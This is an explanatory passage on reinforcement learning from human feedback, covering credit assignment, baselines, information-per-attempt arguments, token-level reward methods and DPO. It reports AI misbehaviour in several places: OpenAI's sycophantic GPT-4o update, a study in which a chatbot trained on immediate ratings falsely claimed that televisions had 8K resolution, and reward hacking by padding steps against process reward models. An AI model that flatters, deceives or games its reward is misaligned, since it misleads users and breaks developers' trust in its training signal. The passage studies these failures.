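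A modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 3 points ahead. With a weight of 80% on the primary signal and 20% on user ratings, the frank answer leads by 0.2 points. With weights of 70% and 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and training pushes the policy towards flattery.

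In its early assessment, OpenAI didn't blame a faulty reward model or too much training against one, and it didn't explain how it turned the ratings into a reward. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter account from earlier that week, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The ratings may have accurately recorded users' immediate reactions but been a poor guide to what would serve them over time.

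Before release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were not explicitly checking for sycophancy, and no evaluation used to approve releases measured it. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of these results and later called this the wrong decision.

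The user trial was a weak check for sycophancy. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured success by the same kind of feedback that the update had begun to reward. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good.

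## One reward at the end of a long answer

Even a reward model that scored every answer correctly would give the policy only one number for the hundreds of choices it makes while writing. Working out which choices raised or lowered the score is called credit assignment.

Chaudhari and colleagues describe writing an answer as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the policy acts by choosing the next token. Adding that token produces the next state, so the only randomness is in the policy's choices. The reward model gives no reward until the policy ends the answer.

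### The same reward for every token

Training aims to raise the average reward, which is the sum over all answers of π(y | x) · R(x, y), where R(x, y) is the reward for the finished answer. Changing the policy's parameters changes only the probabilities π. The gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, and the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The gradient of the average reward is therefore the average, over answers the policy writes, of

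R(x, y) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

Here Σₜ sums the terms for all the tokens, and each ∇ term is the change in parameters that would raise one token's log-probability fastest. This is the policy gradient, the starting point for PPO, GRPO and similar algorithms. The same R multiplies every term, so if answer B scores badly because it leaves the bear at the beach, the update also makes its lively opening less probable.

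In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, describes learning from a single final reward as "sucking supervision through a straw". In his example, a model makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and gets three right. Training then makes every token of those three attempts more probable, including any mistaken steps before the solution.

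That is true of a single update, but a wrong step will also appear in failed attempts, where training makes it less probable. If the step makes failure more likely, the decreases outweigh the increases on average. Tokens in the same answer also get updates of different sizes, even though they share the same R. The change to a token's own output score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the policy gave that token. A token with a probability of 99% gets a fiftieth of the update of one with a probability of 50%. The policy gradient points in the right direction on average, but the late reward makes it noisy.

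### How much noise?

Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, and the policy picks each one at random from two options, one of which adds 1 to the reward while the other subtracts 1. The learner sees only the total. To estimate the effect of position i, it records its choice there as cᵢ = +1 or −1 and multiplies this by the total. If +1 is the better option everywhere, the result is

cᵢ · (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₂₀₀) = 1 + 199 random terms, each +1 or −1

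The 1 is the true effect of the position, because cᵢ² = 1. The other terms average to zero, but their combined variance is 199, so the noise is typically about 14 times as large as the signal. Averaging over n answers divides the variance by n, so it takes about 200 answers to make the noise as small as the signal. Even then, the learner would get the direction wrong at about one position in six. Reducing the noise to a tenth of the signal would take about 20,000 answers.

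The same 200 answers can be used for all 200 positions, so the number of answers needed grows in proportion to the answer's length, not its square. But one answer would be enough if each token's contribution could be measured separately.

Real text is easier in one way, because most tokens are nearly determined by the text before them. If only 20 of the 200 tokens affected the reward, the variance for each of those would be 19, and about 20 answers would be enough. But the effect of a token usually depends on the tokens around it, which makes the problem harder.

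### What baselines and value functions repair

The noise gets much worse if the rewards have an arbitrary offset, as a reward model's scores do. Adding 100 to every total in the example would raise the variance from 199 to 10,199. Every answer would also have a positive reward, so each update would make the sampled answer more probable, however bad it was.

To remove the offset, the learner subtracts a typical reward b, called a baseline, from R. This doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, so the updates from a constant reward cancel out on average. The simplest baseline is a running average of past rewards. It works poorly when prompts differ in difficulty, since almost any answer to an easy prompt may earn a high score.

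Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each answer's score with the average for the same prompt and usually divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. A similar method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), compares each score with the average of the others. If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, RLOO gives the best one a signal of 3 − 1.67 = 1.33. If they all score the same, every signal is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Both methods still give every token in an answer the same signal.

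A value function can help distinguish the tokens that improved an answer from those that hurt it. It is a network that takes an unfinished answer and predicts the average reward the policy will get by finishing it. If the prediction drops after a sentence, that sentence was probably a mistake. PPO trains such a network, often called the critic, alongside the policy. The table shows how much noise each approach would leave in the 200-token example if the critic were perfect.

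| Signal given to each token | Variance of the noise |
|---|---|
| Total reward with an irrelevant 100 points added | 10,199 |
| Reward minus the average of seven other answers | 228 |
| Reward minus the true average reward | 199 |
| Reward minus the value of the answer so far | 100 on average |
| Change in value when the token is added | 0 |

A critic would solve credit assignment if its predictions were perfect, but it has to learn them from the same final rewards as the policy. Where its predictions are wrong, it credits the wrong tokens. This error is a bias, so more samples don't remove it.

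PPO has a setting, λ, that balances the two. At 0 it relies on changes in the critic's predictions, as in the last row of the table, and at 1 it uses the actual final reward, as in the row above. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) tried four values on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and found that the reward fell steadily as λ went from 1 to 0. In these experiments, the critic's bias did more harm than the noise it removed.

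### The whole answer as one action

Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that RLHF doesn't need to estimate the value of unfinished answers. Since the reward is given for the whole answer, they treat writing the answer as a single action. They optimise the policy with REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that applies the policy gradient with a simple baseline. On summaries and assistant dialogues, this method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the model and dataset. It also saved memory, because PPO can require four models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic.

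The noise calculation still applies when the answer counts as one action. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the noise matters less because pretraining and supervised fine-tuning have already concentrated the policy's probability on a few tokens at each step. The policy therefore chooses among a modest number of sensible answers, and it can learn which are better even though the reward doesn't show which parts made them better.

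Learning is much harder for a model without that preparation. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained small networks from scratch to reverse strings made from two symbols, with a reward only if the whole string was right. The table shows the share of strings that still contained a mistake at the end of training.

| Length of string | PPO | GRPO | Target policy optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
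| 7 | 12.0% | 14.5% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 26.3% | 27.6% | 8.6% |
| 9 | 90.6% | 30.0% | 6.1% |
| 10 | Over 95% | 50.4% | 7.4% |

With a single reward at the end, PPO learned strings of seven symbols but failed on strings of ten. With a reward for each correct symbol, PPO and a token-level version of GRPO both got 99% of symbols right in strings of ten within about 900 steps, so the difficulty came from the late reward. One reason is that success becomes much rarer as strings get longer. A random string of seven symbols is right once in 128 tries on average, and a string of ten once in 1,024.

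Kaddour's own method performed far better with the same late reward, so the damage from a late reward depends partly on how the algorithm uses it. The method gives each of eight sampled answers a target probability, proportional to its current probability times exp(standardised score), and stops changing the policy once it matches these targets. If one answer in eight succeeds, its target odds against each of the others are about 20 times its current odds. When every method used the same number of sampled answers, Kaddour's still had the lowest error at every length. At ten symbols its error was 19%, compared with 49% for GRPO.

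### When more samples don't help

Averaging over many answers can identify a good choice only if that choice raises the reward. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) describes agents that have to gather information before they answer. Their rewards went up during training, but they didn't learn to gather more information.

The researchers kept the agents' actions the same but replaced their way of drawing conclusions with a more reliable one, such as fixed rules or a stronger model. This showed that the agents' poor conclusions had been hiding the benefit of informative actions. Suppose an agent asks a patient exactly the right question, ignores the reply and gives the wrong diagnosis. The final reward penalises the question along with everything else, however many patients the agent sees. Because the agent can't yet use the replies,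 it has little reason to ask better questions, and so it gets little practice at using informative replies.

### Why people judge whole answers

Labellers could score each sentence as the policy writes it. Chaudhari and colleagues consider this unnatural because people rarely judge incomplete text. They call late feedback a constraint inherent in language. Whether a sentence is good often depends on what follows. A story that leaves the bear at the beach is faulty only if it ends there, and an odd remark may be the start of a joke.

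For the same reason, some methods for handling late rewards in other fields don't transfer directly to text. A robot can learn from pieces of several attempts joined together, but half of one answer followed by half of another is usually nonsense. The remaining option is to divide the judgement of a complete answer among its parts, which takes either more of the labeller's time or another model.

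### Ratings that come before the consequences

People may also rate advice before they know how it turned out. A customer can rate a chatbot's television recommendation highly, then find out days later that the television lacks the feature they wanted. OpenAI cited this kind of short-term feedback when explaining its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot had the prices and eight features of three products. The customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, but could learn about the features only by asking. The customer then bought one product or none. Buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying an unsuitable product −1. The utility of buying a suitable product was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid,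 so paying $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 gave 0.8.

An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the chatbot can change those expectations. Suppose a television has a 20% chance of meeting the customer's requirement and is the cheapest option if it does. Its expected utility is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the chatbot convinces the customer that the chance is 90%, the customer expects a utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and rates the advice on that basis. Training on such ratings rewards the chatbot for raising expectations, whether or not the television meets the requirement.

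In Liang and colleagues' solution, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback. A language model with 70 billion parameters played the customer, simulated what happened after the purchase and compared pairs of conversations. They trained Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 10,000 comparisons per task, using both PPO and DPO.

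When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, customer satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero, meaning the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the options had it.

The team then tested two of the trained chatbots with 200 people recruited through Prolific, in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the product.

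| Measure | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why an ordinary user trial could miss the problem, because people liked both chatbots equally until they learned what they had bought. The differences in the other rows are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. But a language model supplied all the training feedback, so the study doesn't show that ratings from real customers would have taught the chatbot to deceive them as quickly.

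Hindsight is also unusually easy to simulate here, because the product table already contains the answer. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator needn't be accurate as long as it doesn't see the conversation, because the chatbot then gains nothing by making false claims. This protects against deception but not bad advice. If the simulator overrates expensive televisions, the chatbot will learn to recommend them, even if everything it says about them is true. Simulating the results of medical or career advice would mean predicting events over months or years, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect need more elaborate methods.

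### About one bit per attempt

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses information theory to describe the drawback of late rewards. Supervised learning provides some information with every token, while policy gradient methods provide a roughly fixed amount per episode, or complete attempt. When an episode has thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning therefore provides about a thousand times less information per token than supervised learning.

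The company, an AI developer, tested a prediction of this argument using LoRA, a technique that freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. It used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which provide 320,000 bits of information at one bit per attempt. The smallest possible LoRA for the model had 3 million parameters, and it learned as well as full fine-tuning did. This fits the argument but doesn't test it closely, because 3 million parameters at 16 bits each can hold 150 times that much information.

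The philosopher Toby Ord develops the argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Ord estimates that each token in pretraining supplies at most 16 bits of information early on and about 3 bits later. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before its answer is marked right or wrong, and an agent on a long software task may write a million. That mark supplies at most one bit, which works out to at most 0.0001 bits per token for the reasoning model and 0.000001 for the agent.

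A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt on average, and only if the learner succeeds half the time. At a success rate of one in a thousand, the average is 0.011 bits.

Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that developers typically need to use 10,000 times as much computing power in reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times as much when the model answers. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

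### Human ratings are a different case

These calculations are about automatic checks. Thinking Machines rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, Ord discusses tasks that a machine can check, and Karpathy's example has a known solution. A reward model gives a graded score rather than a yes-or-no verdict, and if the policy can use eight levels, each score provides up to 3 bits of information. Ord allows for graded rewards but doubts that a model could extract more than a few bits from one.

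RLHF answers also tend to be shorter. Three bits for a 300-token answer is 0.01 bits per token, 100 times Ord's figure for reasoning problems and 10,000 times the figure for long agent tasks.

The late reward slows the policy's learning, but a reward model's scores also can't contain more information about people than the model learned from their labels and from pretraining. InstructGPT's rankings contained at most 610,000 bits. Its policy trained on 256,000 answers, whose scores could have carried 768,000 bits at 3 bits each. Scoring millions more answers would have helped the policy learn what the reward model already represented, but would have added no information about what the labellers wanted.

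### What a few bits can do

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, at first accepted Ord's reasoning but found it hard to reconcile with how well reinforcement learning works. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Millidge notes that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten steps. With 512 answers per step, as in InstructGPT's training, ten steps of right-or-wrong rewards provide at most 5,120 bits.

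Millidge's explanation, which he labels speculative, is that the bits differ in value. Most of what a model learns in pretraining is irrelevant to any particular task. A reward for success supplies very little information, but all of it concerns the task. Ord similarly concedes that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is of little use.

A few bits can also make a large difference if the model can already do the task occasionally. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of N fixed candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits. Picking the best of eight training runs therefore conveys at most three bits, even though that run may score far higher than the rest. If a policy writes an excellent answer one time in a thousand, about ten bits are enough to single out that kind of answer. Pretraining has already supplied the knowledge needed to write it.

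Imitating a model's own successful answers does worse in practice than reinforcement learning. Millidge takes this as evidence that bits per token are not what matters, because if they were, imitation should win easily by providing a signal at every token. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because imitation provides little new information. The model wrote the answers itself, so it learns only which ones succeeded. Imitation also discards the failures. When Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO, which learns from every sampled answer, with a method that imitates only the best one, RLOO did better on every dataset and model they tried.

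Millidge also assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants. This is reasonable for a mathematics problem with a known answer. In RLHF, a reward model that favours long answers also gives a targeted signal, and the policy will learn to write long answers as efficiently as it would learn what the developer wants.

### The pessimistic claims in late 2026

Receiving one bit per attempt has not prevented models from learning long and difficult tasks. Ord cites a trend in which the length of software tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, doubles every seven months. OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour and a half. At that pace, models would succeed half the time on tasks of about 11 hours by December 2026. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more,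 and they have proved famous conjectures in mathematics. Rewards for final outcomes played a large part in training models for such work, although the leading developers don't publish enough to separate the effect of these rewards from that of better pretraining data and other methods.

The pessimistic case is partly right. Millidge agrees that reinforcement learning can't teach a model language from scratch, and that it teaches a model almost nothing through tasks at which the model never succeeds. Developers therefore add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to predict examples of the kind of work it will later practise. This raises its success rate enough for the final rewards to be useful. RLHF depends less on this step, because a reward model can score one poor answer above another.

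Karpathy complained that models never review which parts of an attempt went well. That is also less true than it was, since methods such as SDPO now use written feedback to give each token its own signal. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* recommends asking evaluators for written feedback on research agents, whose runs last 5 to 30 minutes and leave detailed logs that a single score does not reflect.

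Ord expected reinforcement learning to produce great depth in the tasks developers train for, but fewer unplanned gains elsewhere than pretraining, which improved models at thousands of things nobody had in mind. Millidge, writing nine months later, rejects much of the argument from inefficiency but describes the same pattern. He says reinforcement learning brings sudden, dramatic improvement on the rewarded tasks and little change, or a slight decline, on the others.

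## Rewards for parts of an answer

A single late reward doesn't show which part of an answer earned it, so developers have tried to reward the parts separately. They can pay people to judge spans or steps, which adds information about what people want. Or they can have a program divide the reward model's score among the tokens. This costs far less but adds no human judgement, so at best it helps the policy learn faster what the reward model already represents.

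### Human labels on spans and steps

For *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues had annotators mark irrelevant, repetitive or wrong passages in long answers to factual questions, and note missing information. They trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. Policies trained on these rewards did better than those trained on overall preferences. But the relevance model gave higher scores to short answers and the completeness model to long ones, so the developers still had to decide how to weight them.

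In mathematics the obvious unit is a step of the solution, and two early studies seemed to disagree about whether labelling steps was worthwhile. Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that, on grade-school problems, labels on steps and labels on final answers led to about the same share of correct final answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clear advantage for step labels on competition problems. They trained a process reward model, which scores each step, and used it to choose one of 1,860 solutions to each problem. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers.

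The two results conflict less than they seem to. Uesato and colleagues also found that they needed step labels, or a reward model that imitated them, to get correct reasoning as well as correct answers. Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. Long solutions to hard problems have more places to go wrong, so the final answer probably tells you less about whether the steps are correct. Lightman and colleagues only picked among finished solutions, so their result doesn't show what happens when a policy trains against step rewards.

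Step labels provide more information than labels on the final answer. Marking the first wrong step in a ten-step solution, or reporting that there is none, has 11 possible outcomes and provides up to 3.5 bits, while marking the answer right or wrong provides at most one. But step labels are expensive to collect. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 of them. If each took 20 seconds of an expert's time at $95 an hour, the labour alone would cost about $420,000.

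Later researchers often replaced the human labels with sampling. They have the policy finish a solution many times from each step and count how often it succeeds. If eight of ten attempts succeed when started just before a step, and two of ten succeed when started just after it, the step gets a credit of −0.6. This requires an automatic check of the final answer, which isn't available for tasks such as writing a story. Even in mathematics, step rewards have proved hard to use for training. DeepSeek reported in its R1 paper (2025) that its attempts to use process reward models, which score each step, were unsuccessful because steps are hard to define and judge, and the policy learns to exploit the reward model.

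### Dividing one score

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) splits the reward model's score among an answer's tokens without new labels. Its method, attention-based credit (ABC), uses the attention weights in the reward model's last layer, which determine how much each token contributes to the calculation of the score. A token with 20% of the attention gets 20% of the score. The reward model already computes these weights, so the method adds almost no computation. However, attention weights can't be negative, so a bad phrase in an answer with a positive score still gets a positive reward.

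Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, instead use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Imagine adding the parts of an answer one at a time, in every possible order. The credit for part i is the average over all orders of

v(S and i) − v(S)

where S is the set of parts already present and v is the reward model's score with the missing parts left blank. An empty answer counts as zero.

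Suppose a reward model scores how favourable a film review is. The prompt is "The film was" and the policy adds "not bad". The score is −1 with only "not" present, −3 with only "bad", and +1 with both.

| Order of adding the words | Change from "not" | Change from "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| "bad", then "not" | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1 |

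The credits always add up to the score of the whole answer, and they can be negative. In one of the paper's examples, a film review, "moving" received +4.0 and "powerful" +2.2, while "disturbing to sit through" received negative credit. ABC gave much of the credit for the same review to the final full stop.

Calculating exact Shapley values for 20 parts requires about a million scores, one for each combination of parts. Cao and colleagues reduce this number by approximating the values and by treating phrases or sentences as single parts. Training a summarisation model with a billion parameters for 1,000 steps took 48 GPU hours when each token was a part and 7 when each phrase was.

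### When the best policy stays the same

Extra rewards can easily change what the policy learns. If a developer pays 0.5 points each time the bear story mentions the seal, a policy can earn 10 points by mentioning it 20 times. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this with potential-based shaping, in which the extra reward for a step is

γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Here Φ, the potential, is any function of the current state (the prompt plus the text so far), and γ is a discount on future rewards, usually 1 for text. When γ is 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the extra rewards add up to Φ(finished answer) − Φ(prompt). If Φ is zero for every finished answer, the extra rewards change the total reward of all answers to a prompt by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

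In the bear story, Φ could be half the number of mentions of the seal so far, dropping to zero when the story ends. Each mention would still add 0.5 to the reward immediately, but the total added would be subtracted at the final token. The rewards from any token onwards would sum to the true final reward minus the potential at that point, so the potential acts as a baseline, much as a critic's prediction does.

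Chan and colleagues appeal to this theorem, as do Cao and colleagues. Chan and colleagues first add the token rewards to the original score, which doubles the total for every answer. The ranking of answers stays the same, but under a KL penalty, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. Their practical version avoids this by mixing the token rewards with the original score so that the total doesn't change.

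Cao and colleagues prove that their Shapley credits leave each answer's total reward unchanged, so any policy earns the same average reward with or without them. This doesn't guarantee that training moves towards the best policy. PPO scores a token by the rewards from that token onwards, on the assumption that earlier rewards don't depend on it. Shapley credits break this assumption, because the credit for a word such as "not" depends on the word that follows.

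Suppose the policy has written "not" and could add "good" or "bad". "Good" alone scores +3 and "not good" scores −2. The Shapley credits in "not good" are −3 for "not" and +1 for "good". In "not bad", "bad" gets −0.5, so training favours "not good", although "not bad" scores 3 points more. For film reviews, Cao and colleagues divided 80% of the score this way and kept 20% for the end. With that split, "good" would still get more reward than "bad" in this example. Keeping more than a third of the score for the end would reverse that, and treating "not bad" as one part would also solve the problem. Rewards rose in all of their experiments, so such cases can't have dominated, but the proof doesn't rule them out.

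The definition of credit in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment, explains the discrepancy. It compares what the policy did with a stated alternative, where both start from the same point and continue in the same way. By this definition, the credit for "bad" relative to "good" is +3. Shapley credits instead compare each word with a blank, which the policy would not write. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that filling the gaps with samples from the policy would be better, but use blanks because they are practical.

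### Token rewards from a preference-trained model

Reinforced token optimisation (RTO) avoids this problem, because each of its token rewards depends only on the text so far. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, first train a model on the comparisons with DPO. PPO then trains the policy, with each token yₜ earning

β₁ log [π_DPO(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / π₀(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)]

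where β₁ sets the strength of these rewards. If DPO raised the probability of "bad" after "not" from 10% to 40%, the logarithm is 1.39. The method also has the usual KL penalty, with weight β₂, and adds a small reward model's score at the end of the answer.

Without that final score, the policy that maximises this objective is proportional to π₀ · (π_DPO / π₀)^(β₁/β₂). If β₁ and β₂ are equal, this is the DPO model. The token rewards therefore contain only what DPO learned from the comparisons. Any improvement over DPO must come from strengthening its preferences, from the whole-answer score, or from training on the policy's own answers.

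Zhong and colleagues also prove that token rewards can greatly reduce the number of answers a learner must try to find the best one. With two options for each of ten tokens, a learner that gets only whole-answer rewards may have to try all 1,024 answers. With token rewards, four tries can be enough if the ideal model that supplies the rewards gives some answer a probability of at least one half. The proof assumes that accurate token rewards are available and does not show how to obtain them.

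### How fine should the rewards be?

Developers can also make credit assignment easier by reducing the number of decisions. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) groups several tokens into one larger action. The policy still writes one token at a time, but the critic and the PPO update treat each group as a unit. The method is ordinary PPO when each group has one token, and close to RLOO or GRPO when one group contains the whole answer. In the paper's experiments, groups of fixed length worked better than groups based on grammar or on how predictable the tokens were.

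The benefit probably comes from relying less on the critic. With PPO's λ at a common value of 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only 0.95²⁹⁹, or about 0.0000002, in the training signal for the first of 300 tokens, so that signal comes almost entirely from the critic's predictions. Putting the tokens into 60 groups of five raises the weight to 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.05.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that very fine-grained rewards can do harm. People judge claims, refusals and tone, not separate tokens, and the reward model's score is already noisy, so dividing it too finely can amplify the noise. Their method first divides the score among sentences. It deletes single words from a sentence, records how the reward model's score changes, and uses a bargaining formula to set each sentence's share. A small network then shifts weight between the tokens of each sentence, within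 limits.

These weights are never negative and multiply the training signal for the whole answer, so they can't reverse its direction as the Shapley credits did for "not good". But a poor sentence in a good answer still becomes more probable, though by a smaller amount.

The evidence that sentences are the right unit is mixed. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the full method beat a version that divided the score only among sentences by 54.5% to 35.4%, with the rest ties. That margin is slightly larger than the one over plain RLHF, which suggests that sentence-level rewards alone brought little improvement. The full method beat a token-only version by less, about 49% to 42%. With a reward model as the judge, however, the sentence-only version did better than the token-only one. The case for sentences is stronger on stability, because token-only rewards were more likely to make early training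 unstable under aggressive settings, although they led to a higher final reward than sentence-only rewards.

### Gains that are hard to compare

The table shows some of the main results. Language models judged all the win rates.

| Method | Model and task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | OpenLLaMA 7B, helpful dialogue | Plain RLHF | Preferred 69.3% of the time |
| SCAR | OpenLLaMA 7B, helpful dialogue | Plain RLHF | Preferred 56.3% of the time |
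| SCAR | OpenLLaMA 7B, helpful dialogue | ABC | Preferred 54.9% of the time |
| SCAR | Pythia 1B, Reddit summaries | Plain RLHF | Preferred 61.2% of the time |
| RTO | Llama 3 8B, general chat | PPO | AlpacaEval 2 score of 27.0%, up from 19.5% |
| MA-RLHF | Gemma models, several tasks | PPO | Same reward 1.7 to 2 times as fast |
| S2T-RLHF | Gemma 2 9B, helpful and harmless dialogue | Plain RLHF | Won 53%, lost 36.5% |
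| S2T-RLHF | Gemma 2 9B, helpful and harmless dialogue | SCAR | Won 48%, lost 43% |

ABC's large advantage over plain RLHF doesn't seem to replicate. If win rates combine as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, SCAR's results against plain RLHF and ABC imply that ABC would beat plain RLHF only about 51% of the time. SCAR's experiment used the same model and dataset as ABC's and built on its code. The S2T-RLHF results, from a different model, imply about 52%.

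Some of the gains may also have little to do with identifying the right tokens. Chan and colleagues tested a uniform baseline, which spread the score evenly over the answer. On the dialogue task, average reward during training was 5.78 with plain RLHF, 6.44 with the uniform baseline and 6.55 with ABC, so the uniform baseline achieved most of the gain. It also kept training stable on long film reviews, where plain RLHF often failed, although the researchers did not search extensively for settings that might have prevented the failures. But on the same dialogue task, Cao and colleagues found that spreading the score evenly lowered the final test reward from 6.93 to 6.17.

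RTO substantially outperforms PPO, but SimPO, a simpler method without reinforcement learning, scored 25.5% on the same AlpacaEval test. RTO's lead over SimPO was larger on Arena-Hard, where they scored 20.3% and 14.5%. Chai and colleagues report improvements of up to 30% in summarisation and code generation, but their human and GPT-4 comparisons used only 50 examples per task. With so few examples, two equally good methods could easily appear to differ by ten points or more.

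Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026. Their settings vary too much to combine the results into a ranking, so the survey instead examines whether papers report details such as equal computing budgets, overhead and uncertainty. Of the 56 papers whose main contribution is a way of assigning credit, 21 concern reasoning, 31 concern agents or a mixture, and four concern several agents working together. There is no separate category for human preferences. Research has moved towards tasks where late rewards cause more trouble, such as a software benchmark on which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

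In *ARCA*, Lafuente-Mercado (2026) argues that when a model is trained with LoRA, token weights based on the policy's own probabilities can become nearly equal or concentrate on a few arbitrary tokens. A study that finds no benefit from token-level credit may therefore have tested weights that contained almost no information.

### What dividing a score cannot correct

In the earlier drug example, a pharmacist who marks the dangerous dose as wrong gives the reward model new information. Dividing the existing score can only give more credit to what labellers noticed, such as a clear tone. If a reward model gives a useless answer 6 points, its parts still add up to 6, and the policy that maximises the total still overproduces that answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't correct a faulty reward model.

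Chan and colleagues warn that faster learning could bring overoptimisation sooner. They report no sign of this in their experiments but say they did not explore it fully. Cao and colleagues take higher reward at the same KL divergence as evidence that their gains are genuine, but this evidence is weak because the reward comes from the model whose accuracy is in question. The win rates from separate judges are more convincing.

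Some methods also use the reward model to score text unlike anything in its training data. Zhang (2025) criticises earlier methods for scoring unfinished answers in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*. However, SCAR, which Zhang helped develop, scores answers with blanks in them. Errors in those scores can give credit to the wrong words, but they don't change an answer's total reward, so they don't make one finished answer look better than another.

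When the rewards for parts of an answer are summed, the policy can game the total by adding parts. If a process reward model gives every sound step 0.9 points, a three-step solution scores 2.7, and ten correct but pointless steps add another 9. *Stop Summation* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) identified this summing as the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models, and proposed judging a solution by its worst step instead. Padding then doesn't raise the score, but one step wrongly marked as bad can give a good solution a low score. Token rewards carry a similar risk, and Zhong and colleagues report that the whole-answer score in RTO helps to stop answers from becoming extremely long or short.

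When a program can check a task, the check may show which parts of an answer matter. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks the final check into components, such as whether an agent booked a flight, chose the right route and stayed within budget. It traces each component to the actions that affected it and adjusts those actions' credit by a limited amount, or not at all if the evidence is unclear. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way succeeded on 91.0% of simulated household tasks, compared with 72.8% with GRPO. RLHF has no program that can identify why an answer was good, so people would have to supply the components.

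## Alternatives that remove one part of RLHF

Some methods remove a whole component of RLHF rather than just dividing a score among tokens. Direct preference optimisation drops the separate reward model, and AI feedback replaces the human rater with a model. Verifiable rewards replace human judgement with an automatic check, and rubrics replace an overall verdict with written criteria.

### Direct preference optimisation

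Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a policy on comparisons without fitting a reward model first. They start from the formula given earlier for the policy that maximises the RLHF objective. Solved for the reward, it gives β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, so that term cancels out. If a labeller chose answer A over answer B, the loss is

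−log σ(β log[π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β log[π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This is the ordinary reward-model loss, except that β log(π / π₀), the implicit reward, takes the place of the reward model's score. Training needs a dataset of comparisons and two copies of the language model, and the policy doesn't have to write any answers.

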